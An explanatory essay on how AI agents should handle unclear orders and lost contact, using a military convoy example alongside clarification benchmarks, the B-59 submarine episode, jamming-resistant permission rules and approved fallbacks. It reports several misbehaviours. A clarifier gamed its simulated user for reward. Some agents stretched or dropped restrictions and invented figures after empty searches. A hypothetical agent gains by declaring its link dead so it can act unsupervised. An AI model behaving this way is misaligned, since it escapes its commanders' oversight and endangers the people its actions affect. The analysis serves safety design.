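In one example, a customer wants to exchange a pair of trainers. Asking the customer to confirm the size and colour, which they had already given, lowered the average log-probability of the goal from −3.26 to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. Asking how they wanted to pay got a gift-card number and raised the log-probability to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65.

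Deng and colleagues trained the clarifier on 500 simulated retail conversations and tested it on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, it raised the success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent and added only 0.3 steps per task. The trained clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task, while a larger, untrained one asked 2.6 and slightly lowered the success rate. When the researchers varied the limit on questions, success peaked at a moderate limit. They think needless exchanges beyond that point distracted the agent.

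In early training runs, the clarifier learned to exploit the simulated user by repeatedly asking whether it wanted to add anything else. The cooperative user kept revealing more of the goal, so Deng and colleagues had to train the clarifier with a stricter simulated user that reveals nothing in reply to a vague question.

Questions can also come too late with this method, because the clarifier steps in only after the agent has used a tool. In one case, a customer wanted a better cabin for up to 600 dollars, and the agent bought the upgrade before the clarifier asked whether the limit covered the upgrade or the whole trip. The price turned out to be acceptable, but the agent had broken a rule that the customer must confirm first. A convoy that worked this way might drive into the village before asking about it.

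The reward measures how much the model learns about the goal, which differs from the value of information. A reply could reveal a lot about the commander's plans and earn a high reward without changing the convoy's route. Training also requires a written record of the true goal. Customer-service tests include one, but few commanders write down everything they would have wanted.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, used a similar reward in September and added a bonus for asking only when a request is ambiguous. They found that models given only instructions either asked about every query or asked vague questions. Training helped, but they tested it only on answering questions, where the agent takes no actions that might turn out to be wrong.

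### Newer models and missing restrictions

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in October, reports results for newer models, including GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3. It has 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six incomplete versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either vague or missing. The agents made 20,160 runs in all.

The agents asked for clarification in 31.8 per cent of runs when the goal was missing, 15.6 per cent when context was missing and 4.9 per cent when constraints were missing. This is probably because an agent can't get far without a goal but can easily finish a task without knowing what is off limits. With constraints missing, agents completed 77.5 per cent of tasks, about as many as with full instructions. They kept to the unstated constraints in 4.7 per cent of runs, and no run both completed the task and kept to them.

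That zero is partly a result of how the researchers wrote the tasks. In a meeting-scheduling task, for example, they removed the ban on certain protected files and the warnings from the tools that opened them, then told the agent to use any such material that looked useful. An agent that used the files was following this instruction and hardly guessing. The instruction may also have made agents ask less often, so 4.9 per cent is probably not the rate at which they would ask if an order simply left a restriction out.

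Still, the village road is this kind of gap, because it concerns what is allowed and the convoy can reach the infantry company without anyone asking about it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites two earlier studies with similar findings. One found that ten models consistently tended to ask too little. In the other, agents made up missing values for software commands when they should have asked. An agent would be doing the same if it entered "yes" in the route planner's field for minor roads without asking.

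The software around the model also affects how often an agent asks. Huang and colleagues ran every model in four such programs. Agents asked in 26.6 per cent of incomplete tasks with one program, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent with the other three. A force that tests a model in one program and deploys it in another can't assume the model will ask as often.

### Test users who always answer

Most of these experiments depend on a simulated user, a second language model that plays the person giving the instructions. In the tests by Pu and colleagues, this user had a list of the missing details and instructions to supply them exactly. The agents' instructions also stated that critical information might be missing. In Matsnev's tests, a single request for clarification on an incomplete task revealed the whole goal, whatever the agent would have asked.

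In the convoy calculation's terms, the chance of a reply is 1 and the loss from delay is close to zero. A good score therefore shows that an agent can notice missing information and use an answer. The test never requires the agent to ration its questions when each transmission might reveal its position, stop waiting for a reply when the link is down, or use an approved fallback, so the score doesn't measure those abilities.

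Simulated users can also be more helpful than real ones. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares a real user, who complained that a display was not updating properly, with a simulated user, Terra, which identified the programming mistake and proposed the fix. Terra sent messages containing code 3.46 times as often as real users did. An operator who has just woken up is more likely to report a symptom, as the real user did, than to propose a fix.

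A few tests relax these conditions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 in some trials that the user was waiting to answer, and in others that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 trials, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second, and it kept about two thirds of the benefit. It also asked more often about details that mattered. This is good evidence that a model can ration questions when told to. But the executive replied as promptly as anyone else, and the agent didn't have to infer from a failing link how sparing to be with questions.

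In the same researchers' MCP-Atlas tests, the user could give a partial answer, claiming not to remember anything that the original instructions did not contain. But the user always knew the details that the researchers had removed, so the agent could always get what it needed.

Huang and colleagues sent their agents no replies, which comes closest to denied communications. The agents had five minutes for each task, no approved fallback and no warning that nobody would answer. The researchers counted a task as incomplete if the agent stopped to wait, although they accept that waiting can be the right choice. In one run, an agent asked what permissions to set on a shared folder, then left the folder alone and got no credit. A convoy agent that held back in the same way might have done what its commander wanted.

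*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) simulates 7 to 10 days of work with a user who is sometimes unavailable, so that messages go undelivered and requests for approval get no decision. One score measures whether the agent takes as much initiative as the user wants, by preparing something quietly, suggesting it or carrying it out. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, matching the user's preference 52.4 per cent of the time. The score combines periods when the user could and couldn't answer, so it doesn't show what agents do when nobody replies.

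Using language models as judges can also hide the problem. In the same study, AI judges rated Opus 5 highly for understandability and competence despite its frequent mismatches. But thirty human participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale after an agent that had previously respected their wishes went against them, even though its work was correct.

No published test appears to make the user reply late, or to score whether an agent stops waiting at a sensible time. Such a test wouldn't be hard to build. A tester could vary the odds that the link is open and compare how long the agent waits with the best waiting time from the convoy calculation.

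### Acting on a false or stretched premise

An agent can also go wrong when its instructions seem to have already answered a question it still needs to ask. Deng and colleagues describe an airline customer who said that a booking already had travel insurance but that the insurance didn't show up on it. The clarifier asked whether the booking included insurance, and the agent then checked and found none. It did not change the booking and passed the case to a human. The researchers report that the agent acts incorrectly when the question isn't asked.

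The convoy could face the same problem if the commander wrote in its order that everyone had left the village and its cameras then showed lit windows. The order was clear when it was written, but the lit windows suggest that people may be there. The agent should stop relying on the order's description and either ask or take the detour. A test that only removes details from instructions would miss this failure, because here the detail is present but wrong.

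An agent may also read an instruction as allowing more than its author meant. Some of Huang and colleagues' tasks had vague restrictions. The vague version of the meeting task banned only clearly secret material, while the tool descriptions presented the protected files as useful for the final submission. Across all the tasks with vague restrictions, agents kept to the intended limits in 46.6 per cent of runs, against 98.7 per cent with full instructions, and asked in only 5.8 per cent. The descriptions steered agents towards the files, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would stretch an ordinary order. In the convoy example, an agent would make this mistake if it treated "deliver before dawn" as permission to use any road that gets the trucks there in time, and it would also be misreading the commander's purpose.

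Pu and colleagues noticed similar behaviour when they read their agents' attempts. Some agents cut corners or removed restrictions when the instructions were unclear, though the researchers don't report how often.

Such behaviour is especially worrying in an agent that has been out of contact. If it guesses, its commander will later want to know what it assumed and why, and may have only the agent's own account. A log kept by ordinary software can confirm which road the trucks took, but not why the agent chose it.

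## What an agent may conclude from silence

Suppose the agent at the broken bridge has asked headquarters about the village road and heard nothing for ten minutes. The silence could have several causes, and a response that helps in one case can do harm in another.

| Cause of the silence | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| The question never arrived | Send it again in a shorter form, on another radio or from higher ground |
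| The reply got lost on the way back | Ask for a repeat, and listen from somewhere further from the jammer |
| The commander is busy | Ask a deputy, or wait if the trucks have time |
| Headquarters is keeping radio silence | Stop transmitting and keep listening |
| The commander is dead | Ask whoever is next in command |
| The commander has chosen not to answer | Carry on under the existing order |

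None of these causes permits the convoy to use the village road. A commander's death doesn't cancel the order, though it may leave nobody who can explain it. Britain's letters of last resort address this problem for its nuclear submarines. A commander who chooses not to answer may think the order is clear enough, or may be content to let the agent decide. The agent can't tell which, so it should stay within the order it has.

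Repeating the question is right if the first message got lost, but dangerous if headquarters has gone quiet because the enemy is searching for transmitters. The agent can sometimes narrow down the cause of the silence. If the radio at headquarters automatically acknowledges each message, an acknowledgement shows that the question arrived. A missing acknowledgement shows much less, because it could have been lost on the way back. If the convoy still receives routine broadcasts from headquarters, the link works in that direction and a lost reply is less likely. The original order may also give the hours of radio silence, and during those hours the agent should conclude nothing from the lack of an answer.

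### When silence counts as approval

Silence gains some meaning if the agent announces an action and will carry it out unless the commander objects. How much it means depends on the link. Suppose the agent sends "taking village road unless you object", and headquarters always objects if it has forbidden the road. The agent starts with a 0.7 chance that the road is permitted, and r is the chance that its message gets through and any objection gets back. After silence, the chance that the road is permitted is

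0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × (1 − r)).

On a good link, with r at 0.9, this chance is 0.96. At 0.5 it is 0.82, and at 0.1 it is 0.72, barely above the 0.7 it was before the agent sent anything. If the agent had asked an ordinary question, silence would leave the chance unchanged, because a "yes" and a "no" are equally likely to get lost.

At 0.82 the village road narrowly beats the detour in the earlier calculation, so an agent that relied only on that calculation would drive through the village, with more than a one in six chance of breaking a ban. Even 0.96 is only an estimate of what the commander would say. Silence counts as approval only if the commander agreed to that beforehand, because otherwise the commander doesn't know that ignoring a message has consequences. A sensible agreement would name the action and set a time limit that starts only once headquarters' radio has acknowledged the message.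 A commander could also agree that silence counts even if the message never arrives, but that is a fallback, and the commander should approve it as one.

Language models sometimes treat an empty result as an answer. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on ordinary search tasks, using commercial databases that return an empty list, with no error, for an unrecognised term. One service returned 28,417 people for "vp" and none for "vice_president". In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models tried another term only 11 times and never found the data. In 41 per cent of these runs they told the user that nothing existed, sometimes with a caveat, and in 12 per cent they made up a figure. An agent that reads an empty inbox as "no objection" would make a similar mistake.

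A clearer message helps with some models. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the relevant articles from a search index and had the search tool report that it had found nothing. Three models (two versions of Qwen3, and Claude Haiku 4.5) declined to answer 79.5 per cent of the time after a bare "null" marker, 83.7 per cent after an explanation, and 92.5 per cent when the message also suggested trying another search or answering "unknown". Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only about 3 per cent of the time after the explanation and otherwise answered from memory. This was a defensible choice, since they answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly without any supporting text. But a model's training can't tell it what a particular commander decided about a particular village tonight. The convoy's radio should report "not acknowledged,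 may not have arrived", and the software around the model should keep the village road blocked however the model interprets that message.

### The submarine B-59

In October 1962 a Soviet submarine captain had to decide what silence meant while American ships set off explosions around him. His was one of four diesel submarines the Soviet Union had sent towards Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo, and the U.S. Navy was hunting them. Moscow broadcast to them once a day, at midnight Moscow time, which was four in the afternoon where they were. To listen, a submarine had to come close to the surface in daylight and raise an antenna. *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (Drent, 2003) reports that at least one crew asked without success for a later broadcast, and that another submarine, B-36, needed 48 attempts to send a single report.

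On 27 October the Americans located the submarine B-59 and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives that served as a signal to surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, describes what followed in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was above 45°C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. He shouted that "maybe the war has already started up there" and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. After consulting Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and the deputy political officer, he decided to surface instead.

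Moscow's silence was no evidence of war, because a submarine deep underwater would have heard nothing whether or not war had begun. The explosions were better evidence, but they could have been either an attack or a signal.

Orlov's account of the order is disputed. Burr and Blanton (2002), in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis*, note that the other submarine commanders don't believe Savitsky gave it. The National Security Archive (2022) gives a different account from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other three submarines. Ketov says B-59 had already surfaced when low-flying aircraft and searchlights convinced Savitsky that he was under attack. Savitsky called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signaller and his equipment were blocking the way down. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky, and the order never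 reached the torpedo officer.

In his 1997 talk, *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, Arkhipov mentions neither the order nor his own part in stopping it. He describes the emergency dive only as something that could have happened, and recalls aircraft firing past the submarine. Drent doubts there was any gunfire, because the aircraft usually blamed for it carried no machine guns.

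The sources also conflict on what Savitsky knew and what he was allowed to do. The United States had told the Soviet government what the explosive signals meant. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the submarine commanders say they never received this message, while Drent writes that B-59 did receive it. According to the Archive, the captains had spoken instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull. Drent considers it more credible that they needed a special order from the defence minister.

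Surfacing let the crew recharge the batteries, breathe fresh air and exchange signals with the American ships. In Ketov's version, surfacing also brought on the most dangerous moment, but Arkhipov could see what the Americans were doing only because he was on the conning tower. The crew still lacked a full picture, and Arkhipov says they learned how close war had been only when they got home. Surfacing also gave away their position for about two days, until B-59 dived and escaped on 29 October, according to an American ship's log that Drent cites. Savitsky had little choice, since the flat batteries would soon have forced him to surface anyway.

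An agent out of contact can look for evidence that doesn't depend on the broken link. For example, the convoy might reach the infantry company on a different radio and ask whether the company has heard that the village is off limits.

### How an enemy can use lost contact

The Americans hunting B-59 did not know about its nuclear torpedo and had no plan to exploit its isolation. But an enemy who understands an agent's rules can choose when to cut the link.

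If an agent may do more after losing contact, an enemy can trigger that wider authority by jamming. Suppose the convoy may take any road after fifteen minutes without a reply. An enemy waiting in the village then only has to jam the radio for fifteen minutes. Restricting the agent when it loses contact lets the enemy disable it instead. A convoy with orders to halt when the link fails will stand still for as long as the jamming lasts, and the company will get no ammunition.

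Leaving the permissions unchanged avoids both problems, but it isn't always safe, because jamming can also remove the information a permission depends on. For example, a weapon that has lost satellite navigation may no longer be able to determine whether it is inside the area where its commander allowed it to attack.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed an answer in August 2026 in an article for the Modern War Institute. He argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it fails, and regain it only after sustained good evidence, independent confirmation or fresh input from an operator. He sets out a process in four parts:

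1. Before the mission, planners list the evidence each action requires. Attacking a target might require healthy sensors, a confirmed identity and a reliable position, while flying home requires much less.
2. They write separate rules for losing and regaining a permission. A failure takes effect immediately, but recovery has to last long enough to show that conditions really have improved.
3. The software ties each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the position or the software version changes before the weapon acts, the old permission no longer counts.
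4. Testers attack the recovery rule itself. They plot the weapon's permissions during jamming and look for permissions that return too early or switch back and forth.

Oktenli calls this switching "permission flapping". It happens when one threshold controls both the loss and the recovery of a permission and the signal hovers around it. Heating systems avoid the same problem by using two thresholds. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21. Similarly, a weapon could lose a permission when signal quality falls below 60 per cent and regain it only after five minutes above 80 per cent.

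The first clean signal may also be a trick. An enemy can pause a jammer for a few seconds and give the weapon one good position fix while a decoy is in view. If that fix is enough to restore full permissions, the enemy controls when the weapon may fire. Oktenli adds that intermittent jamming can take fewer resources than continuous jamming and be harder to locate.

He doesn't prescribe how much evidence recovery should take, because a defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different rule from a munition flying near civilians. The rule for withdrawing permissions needs care too. In *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent whose authority fell at once if its readiness score dropped by more than 0.10 in one step, and rose only after three good readings in a row. A symmetric rule, which needed three readings to change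 authority in either direction, took two steps longer to cut the agent's authority when conditions collapsed suddenly.

The researchers then spread the same decline over 5 to 20 steps, and the fast-cutting rule almost never triggered, because no single drop was large enough. On average the agent held more authority than its score justified for 15.9 to 18.9 of the 20 steps, compared with about 10 under the symmetric rule. An enemy could exploit this by turning up a jammer slowly. Planners could fix this by also withdrawing a permission whenever the score falls below a fixed level, which is closer to what Oktenli has in mind.

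### Whether jamming creates a safe zone

Oktenli acknowledges that if lost evidence narrows a weapon's permissions, an enemy can jam continuously to create a zone in which the weapon can't attack. But he argues that leaving the permissions unchanged wouldn't defeat the jamming and would only let the weapon fire on bad evidence. He proposes that planners give each weapon a useful minimum of permitted actions, which he calls a "degraded-mode floor". If it lost permission to attack, a munition could still navigate, watch, track a target, relay data or return. A munition might also keep permission to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors support the attack.

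For weapons, this answers only part of the objection. An enemy is still safe from a munition that can watch but not fire, at least while the jamming lasts. The exception for some targets makes the zone smaller, but it relies on sensors that the enemy may also be attacking. The minimum makes the zone harder to maintain, because the munition can record where the targets are and a jammer that never stops transmitting is easier to find. A force that adopts Oktenli's rule will let some targets escape in return for fewer attacks on the wrong ones.

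Whether an agent may still attack depends largely on what the jamming has disrupted, because its sensors may work even when its radio link does not. If an operator has already approved a target and the sensors can still confirm it, losing the link alone need not end that permission, provided the legal limits on engagement allow the attack. But if the operator must confirm each target just before an attack, the agent cannot attack while the link is jammed, even if it has a list of minimum actions.

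The reply works better for the convoy, because the order already allows the detour and the trucks can take it while out of contact. In the earlier example, jamming can deprive the agent of an answer worth 42, but the agent still has a course worth 40. If the detour takes too long to be useful, though, the jammer has stopped the delivery. A predictable minimum also helps the enemy, who will know where to lay mines if the convoy always takes the same detour. The commander could reduce that risk by allowing several routes in the original order and letting the agent choose.

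### When contact returns

When the link is restored, the agent can ask again, but it shouldn't automatically regain all its earlier permissions, because messages may arrive late or out of order. Headquarters might approve use of the village road at one o'clock and forbid it at two, and the agent might receive only the approval, at three.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) deals with a similar problem in financial trading. The paper's software numbers each version of an agent's authority. If it approves an order under version 41 and the agent's trading limit then shrinks, creating version 42, a checkpoint rejects the old order before it reaches the market. This works only if the checkpoint has the current version, which a convoy out of contact may lack. After reconnecting, the agent should therefore ask for the current version before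 it acts on an old approval.

Permissions can also expire. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends time limits, with short ones for high-risk actions, because a cancellation may not reach a disconnected agent promptly. Permission to use the village road, for example, might last half an hour. But the enemy can end a permission by jamming communications until it expires, so permissions that the agent needs to stay useful, such as permission to take the detour, should last longer.

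*SCOPE-DT* (2026) describes a stricter form of recovery, in which the software lists what went wrong and restores normal authority only when new evidence shows each problem has been resolved. The convoy's agent would first report its position, the road it took and any assumptions it made. Headquarters would check these against its current orders, then restore permissions one at a time. If the trucks are already moving on an assumption, the agent should send this report before asking any new question, in case headquarters needs to stop them.

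### An agent that gains from losing contact

The agent itself may have a reason to prefer a dead link. Suppose its developers score it only on delivery, with 100 for the village road, 40 for the detour, and no penalty for breaking a ban. With a working link, the agent has to obey the answer and can expect 82, as before. If losing contact frees it to choose its own road, it gets 100. It therefore gains 18 on average by declaring the link dead early or by not restoring it.

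This problem arises because the agent's goal leaves out something the commander cares about. An agent that counted the harm of breaking a ban would still have reason to seek the answer. But developers can't be sure they have included everything, and the problem can appear even if the agent has no deliberate plan. If training rewards runs in which the link failed, the agent could pick up habits that make failure more likely, such as asking only once, using the weakest radio or stopping in a valley. No published experiment appears to have offered an agent this opportunity, so nobody knows how often current models would take it.

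One remedy is to have something other than the agent test the link. In an earlier Modern War Institute article, published in June 2026, Oktenli proposed putting the check on a system's authority outside the AI model, preferably anchored in hardware the system doesn't control. He was mainly concerned that an enemy could manipulate the model into ignoring its limits, but the same arrangement would suit a link test. Headquarters could send a coded signal every minute, and a separate device on the truck could register contact as lost after a set number of missed signals. The device can't stop the agent from driving into a valley, so it should also record the truck's position and the signal strength for later review.

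The agent should also be required to keep trying to make contact. Ordinary software, rather than the model, can retry each radio on a schedule, except during radio silence. The agent should stop holding the trucks at the bridge when the give-up time worked out earlier arrives, but it should keep listening once they are moving.

The most important remedy is that silence alone should never expand what the agent may do. If the convoy can take only the detour when the link is dead, the agent expects 40 without contact and 82 with it, so it now has a good reason to restore the link. A commander can still approve another road in advance in case the bridge is down. The agent's authority to use that road then comes from the commander, and the separate device, not the agent, should confirm that contact has been lost.

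This remedy creates a smaller, opposite incentive. An agent with fewer options when it lacks contact may gain by claiming that the link still works, or by reading a garbled message as a "yes". The separate device should therefore also check that a message is complete and comes from headquarters before unlocking the village road.

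## Fallbacks approved before contact is lost

The agent can't treat silence as permission for the convoy to use the village road, but the commander can give that permission before the trucks leave. The agent then has an approved fallback. A complete fallback has five parts.

| Part | Example for the convoy | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | The bridge can't carry the trucks, and the link has carried nothing usable for 12 minutes | The agent takes the village road simply because it is quicker |
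| Answer or action | Take the village road | The agent knows the plan has failed but not what to do instead |
| Limits | Pass through once, slowly and without stopping; turn back if people are in the road | The agent parks in the village to try the radio again |
| Expiry | 3 a.m. | The agent relies on the permission after circumstances have changed |
| Approver | The battalion commander, at 9 p.m. | Nobody can confirm the permission, cancel it or answer for it |

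Uncrewed vehicles also come with programmed defaults, which a developer chose without knowing the mission. If the convoy's route planner picks the fastest open road when the planned one is blocked, the trucks will go through the village as they would under the fallback, but no commander will have thought about the people who live there. A default becomes a fallback once a commander has examined and approved it for this mission.

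An agent can also write its own contingency plans. While the link still works, it might note that it will take the village road if the bridge is down. This is still an assumption, because nobody with authority over the village has agreed to it. The agent could turn it into a fallback by getting headquarters to approve it.

### Lost-link routines and other common forms

Civil aviation has well-developed fallbacks because controllers have to keep other aircraft away from one that its pilot can no longer steer. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice from the American aviation regulator, the FAA, defines a "lost link" as the failure of either link between an aircraft and its pilot. Some aircraft then broadcast the code 7400, so that controllers know what has happened, and fly a preprogrammed route. The routine differs between aircraft, but the FAA's *14 CFR Part 91, UAS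 Operations* requires operators to include it in their flight authorization, so it is reviewed, unlike a factory setting. Controllers must also have the routine in its simplest form so that they can predict what the aircraft will do.

Drones that lose contact are usually set to return, circle or land. ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot, by default takes the aircraft to a set height and flies it back to the launch point, where a drone with rotors lands and a fixed-wing aircraft circles. Operators can instead set it to finish a task such as a mapping flight. Somebody has to check beforehand that the routine suits the place. For example, circling works only if the fuel outlasts the interruption, and a drone that flies straight home in a war may lead the enemy to its operators.

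*Lost Communication Procedures*, a template from the drone maker Skydio, requires the pilot to bring the drone back and land it after two minutes without reaching air traffic control by radio or phone. If people or property may be in danger, the pilot must land it immediately.

Military orders contain other kinds of fallback. A branch is an alternative plan that a unit adopts if a stated event occurs, such as the loss of a bridge. An order can also set conditions for continuing, rerouting or aborting. The convoy might be told to continue while at least three of its five trucks are running, reroute around a blocked road, and turn back if it can no longer arrive before daylight.

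Planners also rank the means of communication, usually as primary, alternate, contingency and emergency (a "PACE" plan). The convoy might try its data radio, then voice radio, then a satellite phone, then the infantry company's own network. Each step needs a time limit. If the agent tries each of the four for five minutes, it takes 20 minutes to learn that none of them works, when it was worth waiting at the bridge for only 12.

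### A drone that loses its operator

Matthew Corbett, a US Army intelligence officer at the Army Cyber Institute, describes a more detailed case in *Commander's Intent for Machines*, which the Modern War Institute published in July 2025. In this fictional scenario, a ground unit has to find and destroy certain enemy systems. Its planners have ranked the systems by importance and marked the areas where they expect them to be. The unit launches small drones with cameras and possibly weapons, and jamming soon cuts the drones off from their operators.

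The drones then revert to their key tasks, the part of a commander's intent that lists the main activities a force must carry out. Corbett prefers these to the rest of the intent because they are the easiest part to turn into instructions for a machine. Each drone proceeds as follows:

1. It flies to the listed areas in order. If it has lost satellite navigation as well, it estimates its position from motion sensors and a map that it builds of its surroundings.
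2. In each area, recognition software searches the camera images for the listed systems.
3. If the software finds one, the drone calculates the target's grid coordinates from its own estimated position.
4. The drone flies back towards the place where it lost contact, and on towards its operator, until the link returns.
5. It sends the coordinates, and the operator gives it the same tasks again or new ones.

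People still decide whether to fire on the target and what the drone does next. The drone in the example never uses a weapon, but Corbett accepts that its report would probably lead others to attack. An error in recognizing the target or estimating its position could therefore kill someone. Without satellite navigation, the drone's estimate of its own position becomes less accurate as it flies. The people who receive the coordinates would also need the picture, the time of the sighting and an estimate of the position error.

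Corbett's example doesn't specify whether a drone that finds a rocket launcher in the first of three areas should report at once or search the other two first. If each area takes ten minutes, finishing the list delays the report by 20 minutes, and the launcher may have driven away by then. The commander could settle this in advance by ordering the drone to return immediately if it finds one of the most important systems, and otherwise to finish the list. The search order also has no expiry, so if friendly troops move into one of the areas after the link fails, the drone will go on searching it for enemy equipment.

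Corbett wrote in 2025 that the necessary technology existed but no single military system combined all of it. Drones in Ukraine have some of that technology, including automatic target recognition and navigation assistance, according to CSIS.

### Limits written into the software

A reconnaissance drone can do fairly well with a short list of tasks, but a machine that may attack also needs limits. In *The Autonomous Battlefield*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Petraeus and Flanagan (2026) argue that commanders will have to specify in advance what counts as success and which actions are permitted or prohibited. Commanders would also set geographic boundaries, time limits, permitted targets and the conditions for aborting the mission. Human subordinates need much of this too, but Petraeus and Flanagan think software needs it in far more explicit form, because it acts faster and may be out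 of contact. They want commanders to program the fail-safes rather than assume the machine has them.

In one example, a commander lets autonomous systems strike enemy armoured vehicles moving in a defined corridor, but requires a person to confirm any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. The rule is clear while the link works, but the commander should also specify in advance what happens if the link fails and nobody can confirm a target. The safest reading is that the systems may not attack within those 500 metres until contact returns. A system that sought confirmation only "if available" would attack in the places the rule was meant to protect.

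Petraeus and Flanagan's evidence from combat is weaker than their argument. They describe an assault near Kharkiv in December 2024, in which a Ukrainian brigade used only uncrewed systems and lost none to jamming. But people controlled those machines throughout, watching shared video and timing each step. The assault is good evidence for careful planning and radio discipline, but it did not test machines working alone within encoded limits. Petraeus and Flanagan estimate that thousands of drones can find and strike a target without continuous control, among millions that people fly remotely. They also point out that the US armed forces have no joint doctrine for autonomous formations, so there is no shared format for encoded limits.

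In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, proposes that commanders divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk class, a maximum level of autonomy and a period of validity. Each system would have a certified rating, and only highly rated systems could choose targets on their own in a cell that contained a hospital. The system would carry the map and change its behaviour when it crossed a boundary or a period ended. It would need only its position and a clock to do this, so jamming the link wouldn't remove the limits. A system shouldn't be certified to act alone in a cell if its position error might exceed what the cell can tolerate.

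Every boundary in Carey's scheme has an author, a time stamp and an expiry. After a mistaken attack, investigators could ask whether the commander classified the cell correctly on the information available. The scheme's weak point is keeping the map up to date, which Carey concedes is the real work. A cell that was empty at launch can fill with refugees an hour later, and a drone with no link will still treat it as empty.

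### Choosing which questions to settle

A commander could spend all night answering questions that never come up. A rough score shows which ones deserve an answer before departure:

chance the gap arises × chance of no timely reply × value of the answer.

Suppose the enemy has been shelling bridges, so the convoy has a 0.4 chance of finding this one down. If the bridge is down, the convoy has a 0.6 chance of getting no reply in time. The answer about the village road is worth 42, as calculated earlier, so settling the question beforehand is worth 0.4 × 0.6 × 42, or about 10. The commander can compare this with the time the answer would take. The next table shows this comparison for four questions, using invented numbers.

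| Question | Chance it arises | Chance of no reply | Value of the answer | Score | Minutes needed | Score per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the convoy use the village road if the bridge is down? | 0.4 | 0.6 | 42 | 10.1 | 3 | 3.4 |
| Where should it go if the company has moved? | 0.1 | 0.8 | 90 | 7.2 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Is the ammunition still useful after dawn? | 0.2 | 0.6 | 30 | 3.6 | 2 | 1.8 |
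| Who signs for the delivery? | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |

If a minute of the commander's time is worth 2 on the same scale, the questions about the village and the company's position are worth settling, and the one about dawn falls just short. The village question has the higher total score but takes three minutes, so a commander with only two should settle the question about the company's position instead.

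The score has to use the chance of no reply at the moment the gap arises, which can be much higher than the night's average. An enemy who attacks a bridge may well jam the radios around it. If the chance of no reply at a broken bridge is 0.9, the village question scores about 15.

The score also leaves out the time spent waiting for a reply. With an ordinary fallback, the agent still calls headquarters first, and a ten-minute wait loses 12. A commander who is confident of the answer can let the agent use it without calling. This also avoids the wait, which raises the value to 0.4 × (0.6 × 42 + 12), or about 15, but it gives up the chance of a more current answer from headquarters.

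The agent can help by simulating the planned route and drafting the list of questions. The commander shouldn't rely on that list alone, because models were poor at picking out the decisive facts in Tang and colleagues' tests.

### Why a fallback should expire

So far, the calculation treats an answer from the evening as still correct when the trucks reach the bridge. But families may have returned to the village since then, or another unit may have mined the road. If p is the chance that the permission has lapsed without the agent's knowledge, the village road is worth

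(1 − p) × 100 + p × (−200) = 100 − 300p.

The detour is worth 40, so the village road is better only while p is below 0.2. If the permission has a 2 per cent chance of lapsing each hour, the chance that it has lapsed after t hours is 1 − 0.98^t. This reaches 0.2 after about 11 hours, and from then on the agent does better to ignore the permission and take the detour.

The next table gives this limit, in hours, for other lapse rates and stakes.

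| Chance of lapsing per hour | Original values | Harm of −1,000 instead of −200 | Detour worth 0 instead of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 5.6 | 40 |
| 2% | 11 | 2.8 | 20 |
| 5% | 4.4 | 1.1 | 7.9 |

The size of the harm matters a great deal here, unlike in the decision about asking. Trucks following an old permission will drive into the village, so the permission should expire much earlier if the harm there would be greater. It can expire later if the detour is poor.

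These times are upper limits. At 11 hours the agent has a one in five chance of driving through a village that is now off limits, and few commanders would accept that risk. A steady lapse rate is also a simplification. If headquarters expects refugees to reach the village at four in the morning, the permission should end before four, whatever the formula gives. The hours should run from the last time headquarters confirmed the permission, since headquarters could have cancelled it over a working link.

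Ageing also makes the fallback less valuable. Suppose the trucks reach the bridge six hours after the last confirmation. A "yes" is then worth about 66 instead of 100, the advance answer adds only 18 to the agent's expected result, and the score for the village question falls from 10 to about 4, which is less than the 6 that three minutes of the commander's time are worth. If the link is likely to last until an hour before the convoy reaches the bridge, a commander may therefore do better to settle such a question by radio then.

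Under the Lieber Institute proposal, a machine whose fallback expires drops to its most restrictive mode until somebody loads a new designation. For an attack drone, this means holding fire, but for the convoy it should mean taking the detour rather than stopping on the road.

### The letters of last resort

Britain has long relied on a fallback for its nuclear weapons. Each new prime minister handwrites identical letters telling the commanders of the country's four missile submarines what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. Forces News reports that each letter is kept unread in a safe inside another safe. David Cameron confirmed the practice while prime minister, in a written answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Trident Missiles* (2015).

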